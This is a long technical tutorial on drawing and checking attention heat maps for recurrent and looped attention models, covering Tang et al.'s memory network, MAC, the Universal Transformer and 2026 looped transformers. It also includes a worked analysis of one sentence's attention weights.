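# Attention heat maps across time steps: how to see which words of a sentence a recurrent attention model uses, and how to check what the map shows

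## How a recurrent attention model reads a sentence

A recurrent attention model is a neural network that applies the same attention operation to the same input several times, with each result guiding the next application. Attention is a kind of weighted average. The network gives each word in a sentence an attention weight. The weights add up to 1, and words with larger weights contribute more to the result. Each application is called a step, or in some papers a hop, time step, iteration, recurrence or loop. An attention map shows the weights from all the steps as a grid, with words along one side, steps along the other, and shades of colour showing the size of each weight.

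Since the mid-2010s, researchers have drawn maps of attention weights for networks that translate, answer questions or classify opinions. The maps are appealing because each weight corresponds to a word, while most numbers inside a neural network have no obvious meaning. How much researchers can learn from the weights depends on how the network computes and uses them.

### From words to weights

A sentence enters a neural network as vectors, which are fixed-length lists of numbers. The simplest source is a lookup table with one vector for each word in the vocabulary. *Aspect Level Sentiment Classification with Deep Memory Network* (Tang, Qin and Liu, 2016) takes its word vectors from GloVe, a public collection of vectors for 1.9 million words, each 300 numbers long, and keeps them fixed during training. With such a table, "good" has the same vector in every sentence. Many networks add a layer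 that first mixes information from the surrounding words into each vector. The resulting vectors are contextual, so the one for "good" in "not good" may already reflect the "not".

At each step, the network scores every word vector against a query vector. The starting query comes from the task and may represent a question or a product feature that someone wants an opinion on. The score is a single number, often the dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results.

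The softmax function turns the scores, which can be negative, into weights that are all above zero and add up to 1. It divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three scores would not change the weights, because they depend only on the differences between scores. A word can therefore gain weight just because the scores of the other words fell.

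The network then multiplies each word vector by its weight and adds up the products. This sum is the read-out, and it is what the step passes on. Let x(i) be the vector of word i, u(t) the state of the network after step t, and u(0) the starting query. In the plainest version the state left by one step serves as the query of the next, and one step consists of four lines:

s(t,i) = score of x(i) against u(t−1)

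a(t,i) = exp s(t,i) / Σⱼ exp s(t,j)

r(t) = Σᵢ a(t,i) · x(i)

u(t) = update of u(t−1) with r(t)

The attention map is the table of all the values a(t,i). A made-up example with three words and vectors of two numbers shows what the loop can do. The score is the dot product, the starting query is (3, 0), and the update replaces the old state with the read-out.

| Word | Vector | Weight at step 1 | Weight at step 2 |
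|---|---|---|---|
| film | (0, 0) | 0.045 | 0.002 |
| not | (0, 3) | 0.045 | 0.738 |
| good | (1, 2) | 0.909 | 0.260 |

At step 1, only "good" matches the starting query, so it scores 3 and the other words score 0. The read-out is about (0.91, 1.95), which is mostly the vector of "good". Its large second entry matches "not", so at step 2 "not" scores 5.86 and "good" scores 4.82. The word "not" gets most of the weight at step 2 because step 1 picked up "good", and plotting the steps in order lets readers see this kind of dependence. The vectors in this example were chosen to produce it, and a trained network need not work this way.

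### Three designs

Tang and colleagues built their network to classify opinions about one aspect of a product or service. In "great food but the service was dreadful!" the opinion is positive about the food and negative about the service. The network uses the aspect word's vector as its starting query (for "battery life", the average of the two word vectors) and scores the remaining words. The aspect word itself gets no weight and doesn't appear in the map. At each step, the network adds the read-out to a linear transformation of the previous state. After the last step, a classifier uses the state to label the opinion positive, negative or neutral. All steps share the same parameters, so adding steps doesn't add parameters. On restaurant reviews, accuracy rose from 76.1% with one step to 78.6% with two and 81.0% with nine. On laptop reviews, it improved little after four steps.

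The score in this network is tanh(w·x(i) + v·u(t−1) + b), where w, v and b are trained. The tanh function keeps every score between −1 and 1, so the largest weight can be at most e², or about 7.4, times the smallest. None of the seven context words in the restaurant sentence can get a weight above about 0.55. A map of this network therefore looks diffuse even when the scores are as far apart as the formula allows.

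A more serious limit is that the words keep the same ranking at every step, as long as their vectors stay the same. The query adds the same amount, v·u(t−1), to every word's score inside the tanh, and tanh preserves order. A new query can therefore spread the weights out or bring them closer together, but it cannot move the top weight from one word to another, the way it moved in the example with "not" and "good". The weights that Tang and colleagues print for their sentence keep one order through all five steps, apart from ties due to rounding. A dot product doesn't have this limit, because the query multiplies each word vector.

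*Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (Hudson and Manning, 2018) introduced the MAC network, which answers questions about pictures. It correctly answered 98.9% of the questions in CLEVR, a test set that pairs computer-generated scenes of blocks, balls and cylinders with long questions about how the objects relate. The network runs for twelve steps by default. At each step, a control unit spreads attention over the words of the question, a second unit spreads attention over 196 regions of the picture, and a third writes the retrieved information into a memory. Each step therefore produces two sets of weights, and a map of the sentence uses only the weights over the words.

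The control unit follows the general loop closely. A bidirectional recurrent layer first gives each word a vector that reflects its context, and also produces one vector for the whole question. The query at step t combines that question vector with the previous control state. The unit measures the similarity of the query to each word and applies a softmax to get the attention weights. The weighted sum of the word vectors is the new control state. When Hudson and Manning replaced this attention-based control state with the complete question, overall accuracy dropped by 18.5%.

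Two details of the design affect what a map can show. First, the transformation that prepares the question vector has separate trained parameters for each step. If the weights move from "cylinder" to "ball" between steps 2 and 3, the cause may be what step 2 read out or the parameters step 3 learned in training. Second, the control unit receives no input from the picture or the memory, so the map cannot reflect anything the network found in the picture. The same question about two different pictures produces exactly the same map over its words.

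The Universal Transformer (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) uses a query for every position in the sentence instead of a single query. It is a transformer, a network in which every position attends to every other position. An ordinary transformer does this in a stack of layers with different parameters, while the Universal Transformer applies one layer repeatedly. At each step, the model computes three vectors from each position's current state: a query, a key that queries are scored against, and a value that goes into the read-outs. The score is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the vector length. The model then adds each position's read-out to its current state and passes the sum through a small network, updating all positions at once. It computes several sets of attention weights, called heads, in parallel.

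This design is recurrent because it repeatedly revises the whole sentence, whereas older recurrent networks move along it from left to right. Each revision changes the word vectors, so by the third step the vector at the position of "food" contains information from the rest of the sentence, and weight on that position is no longer simply weight on the word "food". With four heads and four steps, a ten-word sentence yields 1,600 weights, compared with 40 in a network with one query per step. A grid of words by steps shows only the weights of one head for one querying position, or some average. The number of steps can also differ between positions, because one version of the model stops revising a position once a learned halting score passes a threshold, then copies its vector unchanged through the remaining steps.

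### Rereading and writing

In the literature, a "step" can also be one word written by a network that generates text. If that network attends to an input sentence as it writes, it has one set of weights per step, and its grid looks like the grid of a network that rereads a sentence before answering. But each line of the writing network's grid can be labelled with the word produced at that step. A network that rereads a sentence four times before it answers produces only weights at steps 1 to 3, so the reader of the map has to guess what those steps were for.

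Some designs combine the two kinds of time step or fall between them. Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention*, trained a network to decide whether one sentence follows from another. It goes through the second sentence word by word and rereads the first at each word, with a query that includes the previous read-out. Each step corresponds to a word in the second sentence, although the network generates no text. The Universal Transformer has one part that rereads the input and another that writes the output, and the writing part repeats its own steps for each symbol. Anyone who plots "attention by time step" for such a model should say which kind of step the axis shows.

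The attention map comes from recurrent models that write text. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) added attention to a network that translated English into French. Earlier networks of this type encoded the whole English sentence as one vector of fixed length, and their translations got worse as sentences got longer. The new network kept a contextual vector for every English word and computed new weights over these vectors for each French word. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted the weights for four sentences as greyscale grids, from black for 0 to white for 1, with the English words along one side and the French words along the other. Most of the bright cells lie on the diagonal because the two languages mostly keep the same word order. Where "European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne", the bright cells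 run in the opposite direction because French puts the noun first.

Bahdanau and colleagues concluded that the alignments "agree well with our intuition". This is a judgement of plausibility, which is how right an explanation looks to a person. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what determined the model's output. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a map with most of its weight on "dreadful" looks right even if the classifier based its decision on another part of the network. A map may also accurately show what the network used but look wrong because most of its weight is on "but" or the exclamation mark.

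Rocktäschel and colleagues warned early on that attention weights need careful interpretation, because their model could also use information that had not passed through the attention. Plausibility is easier to judge for a translation, where a bilingual reader knows which words should match, than when a model rereads a restaurant review for the third time, where no such standard exists.

### Looped transformers in 2026

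For some years most language models stacked layers with separate parameters, and repeating layers was a minor line of research. Models with repeated layers have since returned as looped transformers. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a looped transformer as one that gets some or all of its depth by applying shared layers repeatedly to its own internal vectors. In the basic form, optional first layers prepare the input, a core of L layers runs R times, and optional last layers turn the result into a prediction. The sentence passes through R × L layers in the core, but the model stores only L core layers.

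Huginn, a model in the survey with 3.5 billion parameters, repeats a core of four layers, so 32 repetitions make 128 layer passes. Each repetition also receives the same fixed representation of the original input, which makes Huginn similar to the older networks that reread a sentence. Nanbeige4.2-3B, which was trained on 28 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), has a simpler design. It runs one stack of 22 layers twice, according to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka.

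The evidence that looping helps is mixed. Le and colleagues compare a 12-layer block applied twice with 24 separate layers, both trained on 250 billion tokens. The looped model scored higher on mathematical word problems (34.3 against 29.3) but was worse at predicting ordinary text. In *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026), He, Li and colleagues discuss large models that route each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks. They write that earlier work typically settled on two loops, and that the gains from further loops shrink quickly or turn into losses. *Scaling Looped MoE Language Models under Matched Budgets* (2026) reports a more favourable result at a larger scale. After training on a trillion tokens, looped models with 69 and 51 billion parameters beat non-looped models of the same budget by an average of 1.16 and 2.29 percentage points respectively over four benchmarks. *ARLoop*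 (2026) adds a family of fully open looped language models with billions of parameters, which matters here because recording attention weights requires access to a model's internals.

That access is missing for the most prominent suspected case, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026, reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", another name for looping, alarmed some AI safety experts, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* They worried that reasoning would move from the readable text a model writes before it answers into internal loops that people cannot read. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treated the architecture as rumour. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor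 of two of GPT-4's, according to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese account of the dispute.

These models are less convenient to map than the networks of 2016. Each loop contains several layers, each with several heads, so the person drawing the map has to choose which attention operation to follow from loop to loop. A language model also writes one token at a time and runs its loops for each one. If the model loops only twice, the map has only two steps.

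People ask three questions about an attention heat map. The first is where the weight went, which can be answered by recording the weights correctly. The second is whether the output would have been different if the weight had gone elsewhere. Answering that requires changing the weights and measuring what happens. The third is whether the steps form a line of reasoning, in which a later step needs what an earlier one read out. The map can look the same whether they do or not.

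## Recording the weights and drawing the map

Most models compute far more attention weights than one grid can hold, so the first step is to decide which ones to record. For a sentence of 12 tokens, a memory network like that of Tang and colleagues computes 6 × 12 = 72 weights over six steps, and all of them fit on the map. A transformer that repeats one layer with four heads for six steps computes 6 × 4 × 12 × 12 = 3,456 weights, because every position has its own query. If the repeated block contains four layers, as Huginn's does, the total is 13,824.

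### Choosing the weights

Most of the reduction comes from keeping only one query position, usually the one from which the model produces its answer. This leaves 6 × 4 × 12 = 288 weights. The 72 weights for each head again form a grid of words by steps. In a language model, the answer position is the last token of the prompt. Other models use a special marker at the start or end of the input, or an empty padding position after the last word.

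A single row can miss much of what happens, though. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, compared two small looped transformers on a task in which the input gives a starting entity and a chain of relations, and the model has to name the entity at the end of the chain. In one model, a head at the answer position puts its highest weight on the next relation at each step, so the peak in the answer row moves by one token per step. Another head in that model has an equally regular peak, but its row changes at each step because a relation token attends to the token before it and this pairing moves forward. A map of the answer row doesn't show that movement. In the other model, the high weights form a patch near the diagonal of the full position-by-position matrix, two or three positions wide, that moves one or two positions per step. Anyone new to a model should therefore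 look at the full matrices for a few sentences before choosing a row.

Following one head through all the steps is reasonable because the layers are shared, so the same head runs each time. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) recorded the attention weights of eight looped language models at every iteration and found that heads kept their roles throughout the loop, with at most a small drift common to all of them.

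The number of steps should match the number used in training. When Olszowiec and colleagues ran the 1.4-billion-parameter version of Ouro for six iterations instead of the four used in training, its accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 0.605 to 0.580. *LoopVL* (2026) reports a much larger drop for a looped model that answers questions about pictures. The model scored 63.47 on the MMStar benchmark with the two cycles used in training, 58.20 with three and 24.00 with four. A map of the fourth cycle would mostly show a model that no longer works properly.

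Some looped models, including Huginn, also start the loop from random numbers. Two recordings of the same sentence can therefore differ, so the user has to either use the same starting numbers each time or make several recordings and report how much the attention weights vary.

### Getting the weights out of the code

Fast attention code often never produces the weights in a form that can be saved. The plain method builds the full matrix of weights in memory, which is slow for long inputs. Fused code does the scoring, the softmax and the weighted sum in one operation, working through the matrix in small blocks and keeping only the result. PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.scaled_dot_product_attention* returns only the read-out. According to Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, this function is the default in Transformers, a widely used library of language models, and a user who wants the weights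 has to select the plain version, named "eager", when loading a model. The user also has to request the weights in a separate setting, since Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* shows that a model's output otherwise omits them.

By default, PyTorch's ready-made attention layer, *MultiheadAttention*, averages the weights over the heads and returns the result. A user who doesn't know this will record one map and believe it is the only one. An option turns the averaging off.

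Recording code usually attaches to a layer and stores whatever the layer computes under that layer's name. A looped model calls the same layer at every step, so each step's result overwrites the previous one and only the last is kept. To keep them all, the code has to append each result to a list with its step number.

Models process sentences in batches, with shorter sentences padded with filler tokens to match the longest. A mask usually keeps attention away from the padding, but not always. In one of the models that Liang and colleagues studied, padding can receive weight like any other token, so cropping it from the map removes real weight. In the other, padding receives no weight, but the model reads its answer from the last padding position, so deleting the padding rows also deletes the row used for the answer.

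Masks are also easy to get backwards. In one PyTorch function, "true" marks a position that takes part in attention, while in another it marks a position to ignore. Hugging Face warns of a related mistake, which is writing 1 for "keep" and 0 for "remove" in a numeric mask. The code adds the mask to the scores, so 0 keeps a token and only minus infinity removes it.

Many models split rare words into pieces, and the user has to rejoin them to draw a map for human readers. If "dread" receives a weight of 0.20 and "ful" receives 0.30, then "dreadful" receives their sum, 0.50. Averaging the two would give 0.25, and the weights of the sentence would no longer add up to 1. But when the split word is the one attending, each piece has its own full row of weights, and the user can average the rows or keep the last one.

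Summing the weights of a word's tokens favours long words. If attention is spread evenly over all tokens, a three-token word gets three times the weight of a one-token word. Olszowiec and colleagues avoided this by reporting weight relative to uniform attention. For example, a three-token phrase in a 60-token prompt would get 0.05 if every token received the same weight, so an actual weight of 0.10 would be reported as 2.

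After a position halts, its attention rows look normal but have no effect. Dehghani and colleagues' published code for the halting version of the Universal Transformer computes attention for every position at every step, including positions that have already halted. It then multiplies each new vector by an update weight, which is 0 for a halted position, so the new vector is discarded. A recorder still captures the attention row, so the map should show it in grey. The halted word's column stays valid, because other positions can still attend to its frozen vector. The update weight can also be small for a position that is still running. If it is 0.2, the new vector makes up only a fifth of the next state, however bright the row looks.

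Finally, the items on the map may not be words. In the maps that Dehghani and colleagues drew for questions about short stories, each item is a whole sentence, such as "Mary went to the bathroom", because the model adds up each sentence's word vectors before applying attention. Such a map cannot show whether "Mary" or "bathroom" mattered. Other networks first combine neighbouring words, for example three at a time, and then attend to windows such as "was not good". Dividing a window's weight equally among its words gives a map of single words, but the network did not compute that equal split. Labelling each cell with the whole window is safer.

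### Two checks

The weights in each row should add up to 1, apart from rounding. Checking this takes one line of code and catches errors such as cropped padding, word pieces averaged instead of summed, and weights recorded during training, when many models apply dropout to attention. Dropout sets some weights to zero at random and enlarges the rest, so the rows no longer add up to 1.

A row can add up to 1 and still be wrong. In a forum post, *Why are Llama2 attention weights not lower triangular?*, a user printed the weights of one head of Llama 2 for the words "Cats chase dogs", which the model had split into six tokens. All six rows add up to 1. But Llama 2 lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first row should have been 1 followed by five zeros. Instead, it had 0.35 for the first token and a total of 0.65 for the other five. A reply explained that the library's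 default code did not return the mask that hides later tokens. The error affected the recorded weights but not the model's answers.

The better check is to rebuild the read-out from the recorded weights and the word vectors, then compare it with the read-out recorded inside the model. In the earlier example with "film", "not" and "good", the weights of step 1 give (0.91, 1.95), which matches the recorded read-out. If the recorder had stored the weights of step 2 under step 1, the row would still add up to 1, but the rebuilt read-out would be (0.26, 2.73).

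In a transformer, the user has to do the check with the value vectors, separately for each head, before the model combines the heads. Weights averaged across heads will generally fail the check, because each head has its own values. Small differences are normal. According to PyTorch, rounding can make the outputs of its fused and plain versions of attention differ slightly, so it makes sense to record the model's answer under both and confirm that it is the same.

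### Layout and colour

With one row per step, a single grid is enough, and a reader can follow "dreadful" through all the steps by looking down its column. Dehghani and colleagues used a separate panel for each step. Each panel lists the sentences of the story, with a colour bar for each of the four heads. Separate panels have room for more detail, but to follow one sentence across steps, a reader has to compare shades in panels that may be on different pages. Full position-by-position matrices generally need separate panels, since each step already fills a grid.

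When the repeated block has several layers, the order in which the map shows them also matters. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) plots its measurements with either one line for each pass through the block or one line for each layer across the passes. It found that many looped models settle into a constant cycle, in which each layer has its own fixed attention pattern. Suppose a block of four such layers runs six times. If the map's 24 columns follow the order of execution, they form stripes that repeat every four columns, and a reader may conclude that the model keeps returning to the same words. Grouping the columns by layer makes it clear that each layer's pattern stays the same across all six passes.

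The colour scale can make tiny differences between weights look like a pattern. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Interrogation of Attention-Based Models for Natural Language Inference and Machine Comprehension*, rescaled some of their weights to make the differences easier to see. This kind of rescaling replaces each weight a with (a − min) / (max − min), so the smallest weight becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. The invented example below applies it to each step separately.

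| Word | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 1 rescaled | Step 2 rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| service | 0.26 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| was | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| dreadful | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

At step 1 the attention is almost even, and at step 2 nearly all of it is on "service". After rescaling, "service" has the darkest possible colour at both steps, so the network appears to have focused on the word from the start.

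One scale for all steps avoids this. Jaunet, Kervadec and colleagues (2021) used a single hue from beige at 0 to brown at 1 in *VisQA*, a tool for inspecting transformers that answer questions about pictures. Such a scale works well for a short sentence, but it can hide large changes in a long input. In the experiment by Olszowiec and colleagues, Ouro-1.4B's attention to the part of the prompt that stated the answer rose 16-fold within two iterations, to about twice the uniform level. In a prompt of 500 tokens, twice uniform is 0.004 per token, which looks white on a scale from 0 to 1. Another model, LoopUS, lowered its attention to the answer to 1% of uniform, and a linear scale would hide that too. Olszowiec and colleagues plotted attention relative to uniform on a logarithmic scale, where both changes are visible.

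Showing only the top words hides how far their weights are above the others. *REXUP* (Luo, Han and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that attends to question words and picture objects over four steps. The paper's figure colours high-weight words blue and frames high-weight objects, with thicker frames for more important objects. A reader can compare two objects, but two blue words look the same whether their weights are 0.60 and 0.30 or 0.16 and 0.15. Every step also has a top word, even when attention is spread almost evenly.

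Rescaling the weights for part of the input to add up to 1 causes a similar loss. *LoopVL* does this for the picture tokens to study how attention spreads over the image. That is sensible for this purpose, but if the picture receives only 0.10 of all the attention and one region receives 0.06, that region appears with a weight of 0.60. The map should also include the picture's total weight before rescaling.

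Averaging the heads is riskier than any of these choices, because it can completely hide changes in attention between steps. Suppose head A puts all its weight on "not" at step 1 and on "good" at step 2, while head B does the reverse. The average is 0.5 for each word at both steps, so the map shows no change. An averaged map is useful for a first look, but the separate heads should also be available. In VisQA, Jaunet and colleagues display each of the 136 attention maps for one question as a small coloured square that shows how concentrated its weights are, and the user opens the full map by hovering over the square.

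### Measuring spread and movement

Numbers help with comparisons that are hard to make by eye. Entropy measures how widely a step spreads its weight:

H(t) = −Σᵢ a(t,i) · ln a(t,i)

It is 0 if one word has all the weight and ln n if n words share it equally. Its exponential is easier to read, because it is a number of words:

effective number of words = exp H(t)

For weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 and the effective number of words is 2.6. With four equal weights, the values would be 1.39 and 4.

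*LoopVL* divides the entropy by ln N, where N is the number of tokens, so the result lies between 0 and 1 for inputs of any length. N should include only the tokens that the query can attend to. *LoopVL* also uses the Gini measure, which adds up the absolute differences between all pairs of weights, counting each pair twice, and divides the sum by 2N. It is 0 for even attention and grows as attention becomes more concentrated. The squares in VisQA show a third measure, the share of tokens needed to reach 90% of the total weight when the largest weights are added first.

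These measures do not always agree on which step is more concentrated, as two invented rows show.

| Weights | Entropy | Effective number of words | Gini | Share of tokens for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.94 | 2.6 | 0.45 | 75% |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.02 | 2.8 | 0.40 | 50% |

The weights in the upper row are more concentrated than those in the lower row by entropy and Gini, but less concentrated by the 90% measure. It is best to choose the measure before looking at the results.

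The result also depends on whether the weights are averaged before or after measuring. If two heads each put all their weight on a different word, each has an effective number of 1, so the average is 1, but averaging their weights first and then measuring gives 2. *LoopVL* computes entropy for each query and then averages, but computes Gini after averaging the weights over the queries, so its two measures describe slightly different things.

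None of these numbers shows whether the attention moved. The weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) have the same entropy, although the top word is different. Movement between two steps needs a distance, and the simplest is half the sum of the absolute differences:

D(t) = ½ Σᵢ |a(t,i) − a(t−1,i)|

This is the share of the weight that moved between words. It is 0 if nothing moved and 1 if no word has weight at both steps. For the two rows above it is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6, and for the example with "film", "not" and "good" it is 0.69. Some researchers prefer the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p · ln(p/q), but it becomes infinite if a word has weight in p and none in q.

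A useful line under each sentence's map gives the effective number of words at each step and the distance between each pair of steps. These numbers can also be used to test impressions from the map. For example, Dehghani and colleagues wrote that attention in their story maps starts out very uniform and gets sharper in later steps. If so, the effective number should fall from step to step over the whole test set, not only in the stories they printed.

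### Choosing the sentences

The easiest way to mislead with attention maps is to draw a hundred and print the best three. Most people who do this don't mean to deceive. They are looking for a clear example, which means one whose weights fall where a person would put them.

The remedy is to choose the sentences before seeing any maps. A random sample from the test set is enough for many purposes. If some kinds of sentence are rare, the user can first sort the test set into groups, for example by length, whether the sentence contains a negation and whether the model answered correctly, and then sample at random from each group. Jaunet and colleagues did something similar for a study with six experts, balancing their six examples between correct and incorrect predictions and between common and rare answers. They also considered whether the model seemed to rely on a bias in its training data.

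Maps for wrong answers matter most here, because if they look as sensible as the maps for right answers, a sensible look is little evidence of how the network reached its answers. Luo and colleagues discuss examples that their network answers correctly, along with some where they consider its answer as good as the official one or better. On their main test, however, the network was right 73.1% of the time, so a random sample of six questions would have about an 85% chance of containing at least one wrong answer.

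Pairs of nearly identical sentences are a good addition to the random ones. Jaunet and colleagues compared "Is the train blue?" with "Is the train red?" and plotted the difference between the two maps, showing weight that disappeared in blue and weight that appeared in brown. One head linked the colour word to an object only if the object had that colour. Difference maps work only if the words line up, so the two sentences should have the same length and differ in very few places.

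### Comparison maps

A map alone doesn't show what would count as unusual. Three more recordings help with this, and they take little extra work if the user makes them at the same time.

The most neglected comparison is with an untrained copy of the network, which has the same design but random parameters. Any pattern that also appears in its maps cannot come from what the network learned. It may come from the length of the sentence, the position of the words or the scoring formula. Networks that start with ready-made word vectors especially need this comparison, because words with longer vectors can get higher dot products before the network is trained.

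Comparing copies trained from different seeds shows whether a pattern comes from the model's design or from one training run. Researchers often publish maps from only the best copy. Dehghani and colleagues trained ten copies for their story questions and picked the best by its performance on validation data. With 1,000 training examples and all tasks trained together, the halting version's average error was 7.78% using the best run for each task and 11.21% across all ten runs. The maps of an average copy may also be less tidy. A later section describes how much maps can vary with the seed.

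Comparing seeds head by head requires matching the heads first, because they have no fixed order. Head 2 in one copy may do what head 4 does in another. When Jaunet and colleagues compared the same layer in different models, they searched all its heads for the one that corresponded. This search can make the copies look more alike than they are, since the best match among many heads will look similar partly by luck. The untrained copy should go through the same search.

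The average over many sentences shows what the network does regardless of the sentence. If a head always puts most of its weight on the first token or the full stop, the user learns nothing about a particular sentence from a bright full stop on its map. Words in different sentences don't line up, so the user has to average by something the sentences share, such as position, part of speech or role in the task. Liang and colleagues could average the answer row over 64 examples because every input had the same form, with one entity followed by relations. They left out the weight that the answer position gave to itself. Anyone who does this has to say so, because the remaining weights then add up to less than 1. For sentences with no common form, comparing the summary measures is easier. VisQA plots the concentration of each head over about 1,500 question and picture pairs and marks the current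 pair with a red line, so the user can see whether the head's concentration is typical.

### Tools

A plotting library is enough for a grid of 12 words by six steps. Larger tools help when there are many attention heads, or when the user wants to change something and see what happens.

VisQA runs in a web browser and shows the whole network from input to answer. Clicking on a cell of a map highlights every head with a high weight in the same cell. The user can type a new question, or switch off a head by making it spread its weight evenly over all items, and run the model again. In an example from Jaunet and colleagues, the model wrongly answered yes to the question "Are there both knives and pizzas in this image?" for a picture with no knives. Switching off 19 heads that concentrated on the word "both" corrected the answer. Switching off the same heads raised accuracy from 62% to 76% on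 all 34 questions in their evaluation set that contained "and", a gain of about five questions.

The Python library by Liu and colleagues also lets the user edit single weights. In one example, the first sentence is "A woman in a green jacket is drinking tea" and the second is "A woman is drinking green tea". The model wrongly predicted that the second follows from the first, and the map showed a strong link between the two occurrences of "green". Removing that link changed the prediction to neutral, which is correct. The library can also draw the weights as lines between two rows of words, with thicker lines for larger weights. Liu and colleagues found that this makes the strongest links easy to see but becomes cluttered when many weights are high, in which case a grid works better. They also mention earlier systems for editing attention in translation models and for highlighting the phrases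 used in question answering.

These tools were not designed for networks that repeat the same attention operation. A user can load the steps as separate layers, which is fine for viewing. Editing is more complicated because changing a weight at step 2 changes the query at step 3. The tool has to rerun the remaining steps, and the weights it showed for them before the edit no longer apply.

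## Reading a map step by step

Tang and colleagues printed every attention weight for "great food but the service was dreadful!", so you can work through the whole map by hand. The table below shows the weights for the aspect "service". The network ran five steps and correctly labelled the opinion negative.

| Step | great | food | but | the | was | dreadful | ! | *Effective number of words* | *Share of weight that moved* |
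|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 6.2 | – |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 5.2 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 5.3 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 6.6 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 5.2 | 0.23 |

The last two columns are calculated from the printed weights. Some rows add up to 0.99 or 1.01 because of rounding, so the effective number uses each weight divided by its row's total.

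At step 1, "great", "but" and "dreadful" each have a weight of 0.20, and the exclamation mark has slightly less. At step 2, "dreadful" rises to 0.45, and 30% of the total weight shifts between tokens. Almost nothing changes at step 3. Tang and colleagues accurately describe this part of the map, saying that three words contribute equally at first, then "dreadful" gains weight, and the network ends with the right answer.

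Their description leaves out step 4, where "dreadful" falls to 0.28 and attention is more even than at the start. At step 5, "dreadful" recovers to 0.40, but "great" also rises from 0.13 to 0.23, although it describes the food. The focus therefore doesn't sharpen at every step, though a figure with only steps 1, 2 and 5 would give that impression.

### How high a weight can go

A weight of 0.45 sounds moderate, but it is close to the maximum of about 0.55 that the tanh function allows in this sentence. A word reaches the maximum if its own score is 1 and every other word has a score of −1. With n words, its weight is then

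e¹ / (e¹ + (n − 1) · e⁻¹) = e² / (e² + n − 1)

For n = 7, this gives a maximum of 7.39 / 13.39, or about 0.55, so 0.45 is about four-fifths of the maximum. The effective number of words is also limited. With seven words, it cannot fall below about 4.4, even when one word has the maximum weight. The values in the table therefore lie between about 4.4 and 7, and 5.2 is fairly concentrated.

The largest possible weight falls as sentences get longer. It is 0.28 for 20 context words and 0.16 for 40, so long reviews have paler maps. Score differences are easier to compare across sentences. The difference between two words' scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their weights. At step 2, the scores of "dreadful" and "the" differ by ln(0.45 / 0.07) = 1.86, and the largest possible difference is 2.

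### What changed at step 4

It is tempting to read step 4 as a second look at the whole sentence before the network settles on an answer. The scoring formula suggests a duller explanation. Inside the tanh, each word has a fixed value, and the query adds the same shift to all of them. A fit to the printed weights gives these word values:

| great | food | but | the | was | dreadful | ! |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
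| −0.22 | −2.85 | −0.78 | −4.70 | −3.20 | 1.30 | −1.60 |

The shifts for the five steps, measured from step 2, are 3.25, 0, −0.20, −1.45 and 0.63. Together these numbers reproduce all 35 weights to within 0.01. Slightly different values would fit about as well, because the printed weights have only two decimals.

Changing one number, the shift, changes the whole row of the map. At step 1, the large shift pushes four words into the range where tanh is almost flat. "Dreadful" has a sum of 4.55 and the exclamation mark 1.65, but their scores are 1.00 and 0.93, so their weights are nearly equal. At step 4, the negative shift gives "dreadful" a score of −0.15 and every other word a score close to −1. "Dreadful" then gets a little over twice the weight of any other word, whereas at step 2 it had three times the weight of "great".

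This analysis doesn't carry over to other networks, because their scoring formulas are different. The general lesson is to check what the formula allows before interpreting a pattern.

### The same word, the wrong answer

For the aspect "food", the correct label is positive, but the network again predicted negative. Tang and colleagues noticed that here too it gave "dreadful" a larger weight than "great". They suspected that it made this mistake because it had no information about word position, since a word near the aspect is more likely to describe it. They then trained a version that uses position, and it predicted the correct label. The table shows the two opinion words for "food" in both versions.

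| Version | Word | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without position | great | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Without position | dreadful | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| With position | great | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| With position | dreadful | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

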